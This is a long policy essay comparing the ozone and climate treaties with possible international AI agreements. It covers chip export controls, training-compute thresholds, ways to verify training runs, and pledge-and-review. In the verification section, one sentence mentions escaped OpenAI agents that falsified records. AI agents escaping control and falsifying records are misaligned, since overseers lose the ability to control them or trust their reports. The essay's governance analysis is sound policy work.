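The Paris Agreement also involves money, but governments disagree about how much and what counts. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the official count they reached that figure two years late. Critics object that the count includes loans, which the recipients have to repay. In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and India rejected the result as far too small. The Montreal Protocol's fund is much smaller, but governments have less to argue about because it pays the cost of specific projects that both sides have agreed on.

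Paying too much can also encourage the harm that the payments are meant to reduce. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Some manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. Barrett cites an estimate that paying directly for the destruction would have cost less than €100 million, €4.6 billion less than buying the credits.

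In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, it was hard to attract broad membership even with a 10 per cent tariff.

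The club struggles to attract members at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises faster than the penalty for staying out. With the cost curve in FAO's example, quadrupling the carbon price makes a country's cuts sixteen times as expensive, while the tariff hurts it no more than before. Raising the tariff would help, but Barrett argues that more severe punishments are usually less credible, and that countries may retaliate if they regard the penalty as illegitimate. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already big but may destabilise a small one if the targets retaliate. Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change to allow the tariff.

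The European Union has tried a milder measure, under which importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge since January 2026 for the carbon emitted in making these goods. The charge is roughly what European producers pay, minus any carbon price already charged abroad, and the first bills fall due in 2027. Turkey, which sells a large share of its exports to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, partly to keep the money at home.

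The EU charge tests only part of Nordhaus's idea, because it applies only to goods a country exports to Europe, and the country can keep burning coal for everything else. Barrett distinguishes such border taxes, which stop production from moving abroad, from penalties meant to force countries to take part, and notes that the taxes leave most of the free-riding problem in place. The taxes are also harder to calculate, because making two identical steel bars can cause very different emissions depending on how each mill gets its electricity. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel gave up on a similar problem with goods made using CFCs.

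### Advanced chips as the thing to withhold

A trade restriction works best on something that outsiders need and cannot easily make, and advanced AI chips fit this better than CFCs did. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, and the key ones are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips also make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so restricting them would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. Stockpiling offers little protection, because chips improve so quickly that a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier.

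Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor whether governments applied them. Members could export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A non-compliant country could regain access by correcting the problem.

This plan could work without the seven early members that the trade example needed. If the few countries that produce chips agreed to it, even the first outside country asked to join would have nowhere else to buy them. But Montreal's ban mostly protected its members' manufacturers from competition by unregulated factories abroad, so enforcing it was in their interest. A ban on selling chips would cost manufacturers sales, and a government may be tempted to relax it in exchange for something other than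 safety.

American policy since 2022 shows this temptation. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and several allies later joined it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into tiers. Close allies would have free access, and companies in many other countries could buy more chips if they met security standards. This would have been a step towards Belfield's proposal, although the standards mainly aimed to prevent theft and smuggling. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. In December it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. It still barred Nvidia from selling its newest chips to China.

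In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. So buyers without a domestic supply will accept conditions in return for chips. It is less clear whether they would accept limits on how they train AI, because nobody has made this a condition of sale.

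### Offering access and a share of the benefits

An AI equivalent of the Multilateral Fund would have to compensate countries for losses that are harder to price than a factory conversion. A country that agreed not to train frontier models would give up possible income, prestige and military power, and engineers could not calculate the incremental cost. But most governments could not afford to train such models and might settle for guaranteed use of someone else's. Belfield proposes that the international agency promote research and widen access to AI as well as enforce safeguards, just as the nuclear treaty combines restrictions with help for civilian nuclear power.

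India's worry about depending on foreign substitutes would apply more strongly to frontier AI. A refrigerator keeps working after a dispute with its manufacturer, but a company can cut off access within minutes to a model running in its data centres. Giving a country its own copy would solve this, but the recipient could then remove the safeguards or pass the copy on. A compromise would be to place data centres in several member countries under shared control, or to promise access through a treaty that no single supplier could cancel. Either would give recipients more secure access while limiting how many parties hold copies of the model.

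The compensation would also have to avoid the mistake made with HFC-23. Giving countries chips or money in proportion to the frontier training they agreed to stop would reward them for expanding it first, much as CFC producers raised their output before Montreal. Paying for specific costs, such as safety testing or a national regulator, would appeal less to recipients but be harder to exploit.

### Where the comparison with Montreal breaks down

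Apart from the United States, China is the country that an agreement on frontier AI most needs. It is also the main target of the chip controls, which the United States adopted to limit what China could build. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade bans by meeting the members' limits, but China cannot gain full access to American chips by making its AI safer. Belfield argues that a chip agreement would improve on the controls by offering a way to regain access, but expects the agency to start with US allies and without China. For the offer to work, China would have to believe that its rivals would supply the chips once it complied, and it would have good reason to doubt this after years of controls intended to hold it back.

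China is also trying to make the threat irrelevant by producing its own chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that self-sufficiency was years or even decades away, and advanced chips are much harder to make than CFCs. But export controls give Chinese firms a protected market and a strong motive to catch up. They also encourage smuggling and methods of training models with fewer chips. In 1989 China could hold out for better terms than the original treaty offered because it had its own CFC factories, and competitive chip factories would let it do the same in AI. The threat to withhold chips therefore probably gives more leverage in negotiations now than it will in ten years.

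The three stages of Article 4 have rough counterparts in AI. Chips would correspond to CFCs, and data centre equipment and rented computing power to products containing them. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, and governments can require companies to report large foreign customers who rent computing power. Software is the hardest part to control, because governments cannot easily stop someone from sending a copy of a trained model abroad, where it will run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. The counterpart of a circuit board cleaned with CFCs would be a program, drug or design produced with the help of a banned model. A customs inspector would be no more able to detect the model's use than Montreal's technical panel was to detect the solvent.

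## How violations are detected and handled

States that accept a limit want to know whether the others are keeping to it. Reporting is a party's own account of what it has done, verification is a check of that account by others, and enforcement is the response to a breach, from a request for an explanation to a trade ban. The Montreal Protocol has detailed reporting, very little official verification, and penalties that its members have rarely used.

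Better verification can make up for weaker penalties. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a state and other states have a one in four chance of catching it. A penalty deters the state only if it exceeds 40. If the chance of detection rises to four in five, a penalty above 12.5 is enough. Since threats of severe punishment are often not credible, improving detection may be easier than credibly threatening a larger penalty.

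### The Montreal procedure and the Russian case

Every year each party tells the treaty's secretariat how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported. A case can begin when the secretariat notices a problem in these figures, when one party complains about another, or when a party admits that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten governments, elected by the parties, then reviews the case. Solomon and colleagues describe a system in which countries report their own failures and the committee seeks an "amicable solution", which in practice is usually a plan with dated targets.

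The committee only makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. In 1992 the parties adopted a list of possible responses, which starts with money and technical help, moves to formal cautions, and ends with suspending a country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding.

Russia, the first hard case, had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and the duties of a developed country. It therefore had to stop producing CFCs by the start of 1996, while its economy was collapsing. In May 1995 it told the other parties, also on behalf of Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, that the five countries could not meet the deadline. The committee treated this as an admission of future non-compliance.

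Russia wanted more time, but in December 1995 the parties declined to change the deadline. They supported international aid on condition that Russia supplied the missing data and a plan, and they allowed it to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet republics. The other parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection. Much of the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, because the protocol's own Multilateral Fund pays only developing countries. Donors later paid to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

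### Help or penalties

The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes would have expected much of this. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argue that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks money or administrative capacity, or social and economic change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Penalties do little to fix these problems, are expensive to impose, and are rarely agreed on by states. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend openness, technical help and a continuing process in which governments have to justify their conduct to one another.

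George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but think this may only show that states avoid treaties that would require them to change much. They think the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to stop it. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence about what would sustain a deep one.

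Compliance rates cannot settle this, since both sides predict high ones. Cases where a treaty demanded a lot, such as Russia's, are more informative. As Chayes and Chayes would say, Russia lacked the means to comply on time, and aid paid for closing the factories. But the parties could withhold that aid and had limited Russia's export market in the meantime, so it is hard to call this persuasion alone. Russia's case was also easier because making refrigerant gave it no strategic advantage. A government that secretly trained a more powerful AI model than its rivals had might expect such an advantage, which makes the argument of Downs and colleagues much more worrying for AI.

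### The CFC-11 episode

Russia announced its own breach. In the CFC-11 case nobody announced anything, and scientists found the breach in the air.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The parties had agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and they had reported making almost none since 2006. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk as less of it remained.

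Atmospheric measurements provide a check on compliance with the Montreal Protocol. A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average, so without new emissions the gas's concentration would fall by roughly 1.7 per cent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by about 0.85 per cent a year, which means that emissions were replacing about half of the loss. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline then slowed to only 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. It estimates that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an earlier average of 54,000.

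A change in the winds could also slow the decline in CFC-11, by carrying less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models and found that it might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. It could not account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and in the simulations this happened only when emissions increased. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples that were high in CFC-11 also began to be high in other industrial chemicals after 2012, and the winds had carried that air from eastern Asia.

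Old foam was an unlikely source of the emissions. To account for them, the share of its stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Emissions were also falling in the United States, which should have been among the first countries to demolish buildings containing the foam. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

Finding the source took another year. Most monitoring stations are in remote places because scientists built them to sample clean background air. Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, are close enough to industry to record a spike when the wind comes from a polluted area. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, a news release from May 2019, reports that the CFC-11 spikes had grown after 2012. Four modelling groups traced the air back and concluded that emissions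 from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global rise, particularly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The origin of the remainder is unknown because the two stations can't detect emissions from western China and much of the rest of the world has no suitable stations nearby.

Air samples could trace CFC-11 emissions to a province but not to a factory. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency had separately reported that Chinese foam makers were using the chemical. China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants, but the inspectors found much less production than the measurements implied. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol asked for information and commissioned expert reports, but never formally found China in breach.

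Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for perhaps 60 per cent of the fall from the 2014–2017 average, with a wide margin of error. The drop came before the pandemic closed any factories.

The damage to the ozone layer is probably small, though it isn't over. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse, Feng and colleagues, 2019) simulated emissions held at 67,000 tonnes a year and found that they delayed the hole's recovery by well over a decade. The 2019 drop in emissions avoided that delay. But foam holds most of its gas for years, and the unreported production may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock by 2020. That gas will leak out slowly even if nobody makes any more.

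Publicity and China's own inspectors seem to have ended most of the violation without a penalty under the treaty, which supports Chayes and Chayes's view. Downs and colleagues could answer that the Chinese government gave up very little by stopping it. The foam makers were saving money by using a cheap ingredient, and the state had little interest in protecting them.

Solomon and colleagues call the detection quick, which is fair given that the ozone layer takes decades to heal. But emissions had been rising for about five years when the finding appeared, and they took another year to fall.

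### What the rules allowed

The protocol limits the production of ozone-depleting substances for uses that release them. It does not limit their use as feedstock, the raw material a factory turns into another chemical. This exemption seemed harmless in the 1990s, when the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5 per cent of what they produced and expected feedstock use to decline.

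Both assumptions have proved wrong. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate a typical loss of 3.6 per cent: 2.5 percentage points during production, 0.5 in distribution and 0.6 when the factory converts the feedstock into its product. For carbon tetrachloride, one of the most important feedstocks, they use 4.3 per cent. Reported feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. A forecast made in 2000 that assumed level use and a 0.5 per cent loss would have underestimated the 2024 leak by a factor of about 19.

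Environmental policy caused some of this growth. As the protocol restricts HFCs, factories use more carbon tetrachloride to make the chemicals that replace them. Another feedstock goes into a plastic for electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues project that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 at current loss rates, but would do so in 2066 if losses were 0.5 per cent. The seven-year delay depends on guesses about demand for chemicals decades from now, and the likely range is 6 to 11 years. It is of the same order as the delay that people feared from illegal CFC-11, but it can happen without any country breaking a rule. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, the official projection had already slipped from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066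 in a 2022 one, partly because of lawful production and leaks from old equipment, and partly because scientists revised their models.

Countries must report how much feedstock they use, but they do not have to measure how much of it escapes. Scientists discovered the error by comparing the reported tonnage with concentrations in the air.

The same comparison exposed a problem with HFC-23, the by-product that once earned refrigerant makers climate credits. National reports and policies implied that factories were destroying most of it, but Solomon and colleagues estimated that measured emissions in 2017 were about 12,000 tonnes higher than those claims suggested. If it lasted a decade, a gap of that size would warm the climate as much as 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gap remained when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, where KT Press reported calls for better estimates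 and monitoring.

These measurements are not an official part of the protocol. Research groups and individual governments pay for the stations, and Solomon and colleagues want the parties to make regular monitoring of the gases official. The University of Bristol quotes Ray Weiss, one of the scientists involved, as saying that after the CFC-11 finding, the parties began working to extend measurements to regions the existing stations miss. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), citing a WMO bulletin, reports that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer itself is falling. A treaty's reputation for success may make it harder to keep paying for the instruments that could show it was failing.

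### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit a report every two years, and the first was due at the end of 2024. Each report includes an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and describes its progress towards the target it set for itself. The poorest countries and small island states may report less. Outside experts review the report against common guidelines, and other governments can then ask questions in an open session. A compliance committee can take up a case when a country fails to submit a report, but not when it misses its target. The agreement requires the committee to be non-adversarial and non-punitive.

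The reviewers mostly check whether a country has calculated its emissions correctly. An inventory multiplies each activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne of coal. The method works well for fossil fuels, because fuel sales are recorded in tax and trade accounts and the chemistry is simple. It works badly for leaks, for the same reason the 0.5 per cent feedstock figure did. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) measured methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry and found about 60 per cent more than the government's inventory showed.

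Independent measurement of emissions is improving. Satellites can now spot large methane leaks, and Britain and Switzerland compare their emissions inventories with atmospheric measurements. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to check this way. CFC-11 has no natural source, so any unexplained amount points to a factory. But plants, soils and oceans take in and release about twenty times as much carbon each year as people emit by burning fossil fuels, so atmospheric measurements could make it very difficult to catch a country that understated its carbon dioxide emissions by a few per cent.

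### What could play the part of the atmosphere for AI

South Korea and Japan could measure CFC-11 from China without China's permission because the wind carried the gas to them. Nothing comparable crosses a border during a training run. Training uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but so does running trained models to answer customers' questions.

The nearest equivalent may be the finished model. If a company released a model far more capable than its declared computing power could explain, outsiders would have a discrepancy to investigate, as the chemists had. The discrepancy might have an innocent cause, such as a better training method. Outsiders would notice it only after training ended, and they would never see it if the developer kept the model for its own use.

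Other checks could each reveal part of the picture:

| What inspectors could check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How much computing power each country or company has bought | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centres are | What the chips are computing, and small sites |
| Audits of data centres and developers | Whether a declared training run matches its records | Sites that nobody declared |
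| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff |

Chip accounting resembles the way the Montreal Protocol calculates a country's consumption. It would work best for chips sold after an agreement began, since many earlier ones have already changed hands. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power.

Knowing what the chips are doing is the difficult part. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. A developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the snapshots matched the record. This would catch a developer who described a large run as something else. But inspectors would have to handle some of the most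 valuable secrets a company or military has, so they would need equipment that both sides trusted to reveal only whether a rule had been broken.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It suggests that these could eventually give states confidence in one another's compliance, but warns that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attempt to defeat it. The two conclusions are compatible, since a device that needs no scientific breakthrough can still take years to build and test. *Pacing the Frontier* was still calling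 for such work in July 2026.

For now, states could probably check a limit on the number of new large data centres much better than a rule about what happens inside them. Checking a rule that developers must test every model before using it would depend heavily on the developers' own records, which can be wrong even when the company is honest, as happened when the escaped OpenAI agents falsified records.

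### Cheaper training and fixed thresholds

Several laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a California law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and inspectors can relate it to a number of chips.

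A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used to train a model as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active at one time, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It rivalled leading American models on many tests with about a third of the computation set as the European threshold.

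*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the computing power needed would halve six times in four years, so a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a sixty-fourth as many. The table shows how long the computation would take on H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

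| Number of chips | Time needed today | Time needed in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | Under 1 day |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 4.5 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 45 days |

A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The estimate of eight months is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, but even at 14 months the requirement would fall about elevenfold in four years. Better chips would shorten the times further. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to inspect many more sites and harmless projects. CFC regulators never had this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987.

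How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to slow the most advanced developers, inspectors can keep watching the largest data centres, because whoever wants to lead will still benefit from having the most chips. If it is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, inspectors will have more places to watch every year.

The table also shows that inspectors would have little time. A developer with 50,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in two months, while the CFC-11 violation lasted about six years and left the ozone layer mostly unharmed. Governments might still be able to punish the developer if they detected an AI violation afterwards, but that would not remove the model or any copies of it. So inspectors would have to notice the run while it was under way, and governments would have to agree beforehand on who could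 order it to stop.

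## National pledges under public review

Under the Paris Agreement, governments set their own pledges, and its designers hoped that publicity and repeated review would lead them to keep those pledges and gradually strengthen them. The agreement has none of the common limits, trade bans or penalties that made the Montreal Protocol strict. Most international coordination on AI already relies on self-chosen pledges, usually with less review, so the climate record is the best available evidence of what this approach can achieve.

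### Why Kyoto gave way to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was more like the Montreal Protocol. Governments negotiated a binding target for each developed country's average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012, relative to 1990. The European Union had to cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Russia could stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries had no targets, because governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the countries responsible for most past emissions should act first.

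Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that strict, collectively negotiated targets discouraged countries such as the United States from taking part. The Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries probably mattered at least as much. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Without the United States, the protocol did not come into force until 2005.

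Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, so an overshoot of 100 million tonnes meant cutting an extra 130 million later. But each country had to agree to its next target, so it could ask for a looser one or refuse. Canada was far above its limit and left in December 2012, just before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused targets for the second period, which covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions.

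Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), found that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, and that only nine needed to buy emission credits to do so. Much of this compliance came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which happened before any country signed the protocol. This is the kind of high compliance that Downs and colleagues warned against taking as proof of cooperation.

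In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would bind them all. Dozens of them, including China, India and the United States, then submitted voluntary targets. The Paris Agreement later made this fallback its main design.

Wide membership can make up for weak commitments, as long as the commitments produce some cuts that countries would not have made anyway. A treaty that covers 15 per cent of the world's emissions and cuts them by 18 per cent, roughly the terms of Kyoto's second period, lowers global emissions by 2.7 per cent. A 3 per cent cut achieves the same reduction if the treaty covers 90 per cent of emissions.

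### The five-year cycle

The Paris cycle starts with each country's nationally determined contribution (NDC). Many developing countries include two emissions targets in theirs, one they will meet by themselves and a more demanding one that depends on foreign money. Countries have owed a new or updated NDC every five years since 2020, according to the UN climate secretariat's *2022 NDC Synthesis Report* (UNFCCC, 2022). They also report on their emissions and progress every two years.

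Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake, which compares the world's combined effort with the agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The results are meant to inform the next round of NDCs. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030 and move away from fossil fuels. New NDCs, with targets for 2035, were due in 2025. The next stocktake is due in 2028, but National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports doubts that the IPCC will finish its next assessment by then.

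The stocktake does not rate individual countries, but outsiders such as Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, grade governments' targets and policies. Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward — but too slowly, finds UN report* reports that 88 per cent of the new NDCs in the UN's 2025 synthesis mentioned the stocktake's results, which is some evidence that governments pay attention to it. But a government can mention the results without acting on them, so the targets are better evidence of what the review changed.

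### What the agreement legally requires

The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC) that it intends to achieve, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on the results. A party that does all this but misses its target has still complied with the agreement.

The United States insisted that the Paris Agreement not make national emissions targets legally binding. On the last day of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. This new legal duty would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which President Obama had no hope of getting. The organisers changed the word to "should" and presented the change as a technical correction.

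In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that governments have less freedom than this wording suggests. The General Assembly had asked for the opinion after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that each NDC must be more demanding than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and that the NDCs together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court did not require a country to hit its target, but it did require serious efforts to do so. It also found that all states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement keeps some obligations. A state that breaches them may have to pay compensation if someone can show that the breach caused the damage.

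The opinion is not binding. A court applying it would also have to decide how much of the world's shortfall a particular country is responsible for, and the agreement has no formula for dividing it. The opinion may matter most in national courts, which can order their own governments to act.

Governments have been slow to submit new pledges, even though this duty is clearly binding. The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that only 64 countries had submitted new plans shortly before the November 2025 climate conference, although every country's plan was due by September. By the end of August 2026, the secretariat had 127 new NDCs, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). These represented 154 parties, because the European Union and its 27 members file jointly. About 40 parties were then almost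 a year late, and none faced a penalty.

### Pledges and results

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarises the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report. The programme's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), shows that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

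The programme has concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C by a substantial margin. In the best outcome it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then falls. This would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035. The current NDCs would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if every government carried them out in full.

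The UN climate secretariat's synthesis, published in October 2026, gives lower figures. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) reports that the secretariat expects emissions to fall 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if developing countries also meet the targets that depend on foreign money. The figures are lower partly because the synthesis measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. A year earlier the secretariat had expected a 10 per cent cut, but that estimate included the United States and relied on guesses about many plans that countries had not yet submitted.

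Estimates of warming by 2100 have also fallen less than governments hoped. The first two rows below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the third from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), and the last from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| Estimate | Under current policies | If governments keep their NDCs |
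|---|---|---|
| UN Environment Programme, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UN Environment Programme, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UN Environment Programme, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

The UN programme expects that warming would be about 2.1°C if governments also reached their long-term goals of net-zero emissions. Most of those goals are for 2050 or later, when few of today's leaders will be in office.

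Some of the changes in the table have little to do with what countries are doing. Changes in method produced 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) explains that the estimate for NDCs got worse in 2026 because the United States had left and scientists had revised their figures for past emissions. The gap between policies and pledges appears to have narrowed, but Mail & Guardian reports that this is mainly because the UN programme stopped counting the American pledge, which American policies fell far short of.

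### How governments responded in Antalya

Pledge and review relies on governments to respond to a shortfall by doing more. In 2025, the new national pledges (NDCs) were clearly too weak, but WRI, an environmental research institute, found that the annual climate conference had responded only with more voluntary initiatives. The 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, did not agree even that much in its main text.

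The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall political decision called the Antalya Pact. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the pact acknowledged warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, and the conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting it.

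People disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the European Union of threatening to walk out over a demand that more than 100 developing countries did not support. They write for the Third World Network, a group often critical of rich countries. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the European Union then raised objections about trade. The European Union's own explanation was that a weak text would undermine earlier commitments.

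The loss of the pact is less serious than the headlines suggested. Mynet's *Antalya'da düzenlenen COP31 sona erdi*, a Turkish report, notes that most past conferences ended without such an overall decision, and the parties agreed on 36 other items. Two less publicised failures affect the pledge cycle more directly. Governments could not agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, though such guidance would make the plans easier to compare. They also adopted no decision on the programme for raising ambition on emission cuts. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft.

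Each country can strengthen its own pledge at any time, but changing how pledges are reviewed requires every country's consent. A single government that dislikes scrutiny can therefore block a stronger review for all of them.

### How much of the improvement Paris caused

The outlook has improved a good deal since 2015. Before the Paris Agreement, the UN climate secretariat expected emissions to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035. It now expects a small fall if governments keep their pledges, according to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*. The UN Environment Programme said the agreement had played a key role in lowering the warming projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

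Comparing today's outlook with older forecasts shows that the forecasts changed, but not why. Solar power has grown seven times faster since 2015 than forecasters expected, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Anyone who judges Paris by this comparison credits it with all of that unexpected growth, although solar panels had been getting cheaper for forty years. The UN programme also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. That is good evidence that policies work, but governments might have adopted many of them without a treaty.

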